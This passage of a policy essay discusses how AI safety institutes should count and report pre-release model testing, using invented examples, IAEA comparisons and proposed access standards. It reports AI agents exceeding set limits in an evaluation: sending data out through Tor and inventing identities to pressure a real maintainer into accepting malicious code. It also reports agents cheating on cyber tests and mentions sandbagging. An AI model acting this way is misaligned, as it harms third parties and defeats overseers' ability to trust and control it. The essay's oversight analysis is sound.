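The evidence from 2026 suggests that the AI Security Institute (AISI) did not soften its reports to please developers. In August, it disclosed that Anthropic's Mythos 5 was behind most of the unauthorised actions in its July test. On 28 September, four days after news broke of the White House's request to withhold models, AISI published unflattering findings about OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On 23 October, it published a study of why Mythos 5 had attacked real software. An institute anxious to please developers would probably have waited. But outsiders can judge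 only what AISI published, and they would have no public record of a report it shelved.

The proposed American target for published reports could tempt CAISI to concentrate on open-weight models, but that is another prediction. The administration has reportedly paused the reports (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). While the pause lasts, the number of published reports depends more on the administration than on how well CAISI tests.

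### Two institutes and twenty releases

Suppose developers release 20 models in a year, 6 of them major and 14 minor updates. Institute A tests 16 models for five days each, including 4 of the major ones. Institute B tests 5 models, all major, for 20 days each. Institute A reports on 4 of its models early enough for the developer to act before release, and Institute B does so for all 5.

| Measure | Institute A | Institute B | Leader |
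|---|---|---|---|
| Models tested | 16 | 5 | A |
| Coverage of all releases | 80% (16 of 20) | 25% (5 of 20) | A |
| Coverage of major releases | 67% (4 of 6) | 83% (5 of 6) | B |
| Total days of testing | 80 | 100 | B |
| Share of tests reported in time | 25% (4 of 16) | 100% (5 of 5) | B |

A minister could truthfully praise either institute by choosing which row to cite. Even in the last row, the gap looks much smaller as counts of timely reports (4 for A and 5 for B) than as percentages (25% and 100%).

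Combining the measures into one score doesn't resolve the question. The next table shows such a score, a weighted average of coverage of all releases, coverage of major releases and the share of tests reported in time.

| Weights, in that order | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, 20%, 20% | 66 | 52 |
| One third each | 57 | 69 |
| 20%, 40%, 40% | 53 | 78 |

If coverage of major releases and timeliness have equal weights, institute A scores higher whenever coverage of all releases makes up more than about 45% of the score. The data provide no basis for deciding whether it should. Whoever sets the weights therefore decides which institute looks better, and a reader who sees only the final score won't notice that the ranking depends on that choice.

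It is more informative to ask what each institute would find. The earlier formula gives a rough answer, again with two testers, easy flaws that take 40 hours to find on average and hard ones that take 400. If every release has one easy flaw and each major release also has a hard one, the averages are:

| | Institute A | Institute B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy flaws found | 13.8 | 5.0 |
| Easy flaws reported in time | 3.5 | 5.0 |
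| Hard flaws found | 0.7 | 2.8 |

A finds far more easy flaws, but the developers hear about most of them too late to fix them before release. A can expect to find less than one hard flaw in the year. The late reports still have some value, since a developer can repair a filter after launch.

B's approach also has a serious gap, because B never tests the 14 minor updates, and one of those might give a model a new tool that makes it much more dangerous. B also used 25% more testing time than A. A sensible institute would probably combine the two approaches, as AISI meant to do with its 2024 pilot of tiered testing. On a simple count, that institute would score between A and B, although it might well be better than both.

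### When an institute is right to test less

In the summer of 2026, AISI deliberately stopped some of its testing. On 28 July, its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. In that test, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the limits AISI had set. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs.

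In the worst case, an agent invented several identities and used them to press the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. The maintainer refused. AISI shut down the runs within about an hour of the alert and disclosed the incident in August. It found no resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases harm had been narrowly avoided and that this had depended on people being vigilant.

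AISI then paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had restricted the agents' internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reassessed how it designed them. It was also resuming most of its evaluations, according to *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Testing less was the better decision, because if AISI had carried on, a more capable agent might have succeeded where this one failed. But an official who judged the institute by its output would have seen only about two months of low output.

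The same episode shows that some of the earlier tests deserved less credit than a count of test runs would give them, since a count treats faulty and sound runs alike. In some runs, AISI had set up the task wrongly, so that the agent believed it had no legitimate way to succeed. The institute also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access for older models and hadn't reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

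The number of models tested may not have fallen. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, during the pause, and AISI could count it as a pre-release test whether or not it had managed to run its riskiest cyber tests on the model. On 2 December, three months later, Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reported that Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest simulated network AISI had built. A good record would list the tests an institute left out and explain why.

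An institute may also test less because it is using its time well. According to AISI's summary of its partners' work, France's evaluation institute recommends that testers with limited resources first work out which tests could affect a decision. AISI has released a tool that repeats a test only until the result is precise enough. Both practices could reduce the number of tests or runs while making the results more useful.

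### What nuclear inspectors count

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, has published its inspection totals for decades. In recent years it has carried out roughly 2,000 inspections and spent well over 10,000 days in the field each year.

Critics of relying on such totals usually cite Iraq first. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited the nuclear facilities Iraq had declared and found nothing seriously wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was running a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings at the same site. The inspectors counted their visits correctly, but they did not inspect those buildings.

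Governments can also use inspection counts to defend themselves. Iranian officials have often cited their country's large share of IAEA inspections as proof of its openness. But after Iran cut back monitoring in 2021, the agency reported that it could no longer track important activities, including the production of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. An AI company makes a similar argument when it mentions government testing in a launch announcement without saying how deep the testing went.

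The IAEA treats its inspections and days in the field as measures of effort. It reports separately on whether it found signs that countries had diverted nuclear material or hidden nuclear activities. After Iraq, it sought wider access and more information. It later moved from standard inspection requirements for each type of facility towards inspection plans for each country. This change allowed it to inspect declared facilities less often in some countries with large civilian nuclear industries, including Japan and Canada.

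The IAEA has advantages that AISI lacks, such as treaties that give it a right to inspect and lists of declared facilities that let it calculate what share it has inspected. AI institutes could still copy its practice of publishing effort and conclusions separately.

### A record for each release

For an AI model, most of the necessary information would fit on one page. Here is an entry for Heron Public, the invented product with strict safeguards, based on a test that went badly:

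| Item | Entry | What a reader could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Release and purpose | Major release; tests for cyber and biological misuse | The institute chose an important model |
| Access window | 2 to 13 March, with nine working days before launch; two testers; 200 million tokens a day | The testers had little time and limited computing |
| Lead time | Report on 11 March, two days before release; developer approved the release on 10 March | The report arrived after the decision |
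| Checkpoint | Early version only | The results may not apply to the released model |
| Safeguards | Filters off, but the model could still refuse | Refusals may have hidden some abilities |
| Fine-tuning and internals | None | The testers had weak tools for detecting sandbagging |
| Information supplied | A list of safeguards, but no internal test results | The testers couldn't compare their results with the developer's |
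| Findings | One universal jailbreak; biology tests unfinished | The institute found a real flaw but didn't complete the test |
| Response | Filter changed on 20 March; no retest | The fix came a week after release, and nobody outside the company checked it |

The institute would count this test as one in its total, just as it would a four-week test of the final model. The record makes the test's weaknesses obvious without revealing how the jailbreak worked. Keeping it would also take little work, because the institute already knows everything in it except the date of the decision and the details of the response, which have to come from the developer.

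The record also needs an entry for each release the institute didn't test, with the reason. The developer may not have offered the model, or the institute may have turned it down, lacked staff or paused its testing. Without these entries, an institute could improve its average access window by leaving its shortest tests out of the record.

An institute should record the purpose of a test before testing starts. AISI says that members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, to which it belongs, agree that evaluators should specify a test's purpose before developing it and state that purpose in their reports. Without that record, an institute that ran out of time for biology testing could later present the exercise as a completed cyber test.

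Recording how many transcripts someone reviewed would also help. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If an agent gets the right answer by exploiting a mistake in the test, quick automated scoring may record a success that has little to do with hacking skill. Two institutes could report the same score after the same number of days, even if only one had checked what the agent did.

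The record should also include the terms of access. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) proposes that the organisers of joint tests record the terms of access, its duration and how partners can renew it, and that these arrangements cover several years. When it examined Kenya's part in an international test of AI agents, it found no public statement of how long access lasted or whether it was renewable.

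Multi-year terms could also reduce the pressure Bak-Coleman describes. A developer that has already promised access to its next several models has less to withhold after a critical report. It could still break the promise, but the breach would be on record.

### How this compares with existing standards

Several groups have proposed ways to describe outside testing, and an institute could base much of its record on these proposals. Hurel and colleagues recommend that everyone adopt the same terms and tiers of access, which would make records from different countries easier to compare.

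Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including helpful-only versions and the option to switch off filters | Minimal, apart from fuller details of safeguards | At least 20 business days | Minor updates or low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning and output probabilities | Substantial, including how the developer ran its own tests | At least 20 business days | Significant jumps in ability |
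| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive, including full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | Very large jumps, or when a release depends on the results |

They think AL2 is clearly within developers' reach today. But a single level describes past tests poorly. In 2025, Anthropic gave AISI and CAISI helpful-only models, which belong to AL1, and filter scores, which belong to AL2. Yet AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 that year, far less time than even AL1 requires. An institute could claim AL2 for some of this work by rounding up, even though the work didn't reach AL1 if every condition must be met.

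The record should therefore list model access, information and time separately. It can grade information using the levels proposed by Charnock and colleagues. For example, a developer might disclose its internal results by giving a yes-or-no statement, describing its methods or handing over the full reports. METR got something close to the lowest grade for one test, when OpenAI confirmed that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own.

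The three levels describe what a developer provides, so they don't cover lead time, findings or fixes. A developer could meet every condition of AL3 even if it received a damning report the night before launch and released the model anyway.

AEF-1 focuses on the evaluator. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testers, published this standard and checklist on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance* page. Transluce founded and chairs the forum. The standard calls for enough technical access to assess whatever the evaluator is testing, which is more flexible than a fixed level of access but easier to argue about.

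SecureBio, which helped to write AEF-1, has explained how it applies the standard. It publishes the model versions it received, its access window and any effect that poor access had on its judgement of the risk. Developers can ask it to remove confidential business information, but not unfavourable results, and it says whether any removal materially affects its conclusions. Government institutes could adopt most of these practices for the tests they publish. Saying when access was insufficient would be especially useful, because readers can't always tell from the dates alone.

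Bak-Coleman thinks AEF-1's independence rules have large gaps. He says its employment check misses recent jobs at a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. This matters for government institutes too, since their staff have skills that AI companies want. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests rotating evaluators so they don't become too close to a company over repeated tests. That would help, but an institute with few specialists might have to reassign the person who best understands a developer's systems.

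The AI assurance levels (AALs) proposed by Brundage and colleagues measure how much confidence an audit deserves. AAL-1 is the best of current practice. At AAL-2, auditors see more private information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 aren't yet feasible, but at AAL-4 an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. An ordinary pre-release test of one model would probably reach AAL-1 at most, however long it lasted, because it doesn't examine how the company makes decisions or protects its systems.

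Developers and institutes could also game any of these labels. A developer might switch on fine-tuning for only the last two days of a test and advertise AL2 access. An institute might lengthen its recorded lead time by sending the developer an almost empty draft. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise" and propose an official body, modelled on the one that inspects American accounting firms, to oversee private auditors.

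National audit offices could do a similar job for AISI and CAISI by comparing a sample of records with the test logs and emails behind them. They would need technical help to judge the quality of the tests, but not to check dates, versions and whether a problem was ever fixed.

### Reporting without giving away secrets

British ministers have refused to say which models AISI is testing, and a complete public record would conflict with that policy. But some items in the record are far less sensitive than others. Unlike a working jailbreak, which is dangerous to publish, the length of the access window is harmless once the model is on sale. Canada's institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators openly describe a test's purpose and methods but withhold hazardous data and details of jailbreaks, according to the same AISI summary of its partners' work.

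A government worried about commercial secrets could delay publication. An institute might release each entry six months after the model's launch, when the developer will probably have released a newer model. The delay would make the record useless to customers deciding whether to buy the model, but Parliament or Congress could still see whether access windows were shrinking or reports usually arrived late.

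An institute could also publish yearly totals. It might report that it tested 9 of 12 major releases, that its median testing window was eight working days and its shortest three, and that its reports arrived a median of two days before launch. It should include the shortest window because a median can hide a very rushed test. The totals also need to cover enough companies to avoid identifying any one of them. If only one developer released a major model in a quarter, reporting 0% coverage would reveal that this developer had not taken part.

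Some details would have to stay confidential, including the names of companies that refused access and any serious unfixed flaws. The institute could give these to a committee of the legislature. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee is a model for this. It has examined the secret work of the intelligence agencies since 1994, and publishes reports with asterisks in place of sensitive passages. AISI isn't an intelligence agency, so the government would probably have to extend the committee's remit.

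An ordinary parliamentary committee could also receive the record in private. Byrne had trouble arranging a meeting between his committee and AISI in 2026, which is a good argument for a fixed reporting date. US laws often require agencies to send Congress a public report with a classified annex. That would suit CAISI, since some of its testing may now take place in classified settings.

Confidential reporting has drawbacks. Politicians may not understand the tests, although they could still tell if a report arrived after the developer had approved a release. Companies might fear leaks and offer fewer models for testing. The committee would therefore need strict rules on who could read the record. The institute could also leave out trade secrets, since the committee can judge whether testing was shallow or late without them.

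The public would also have to trust a committee whose evidence it couldn't see. Publishing the yearly totals would reduce this problem, because the committee could check them against the full confidential record and announce whether they matched.
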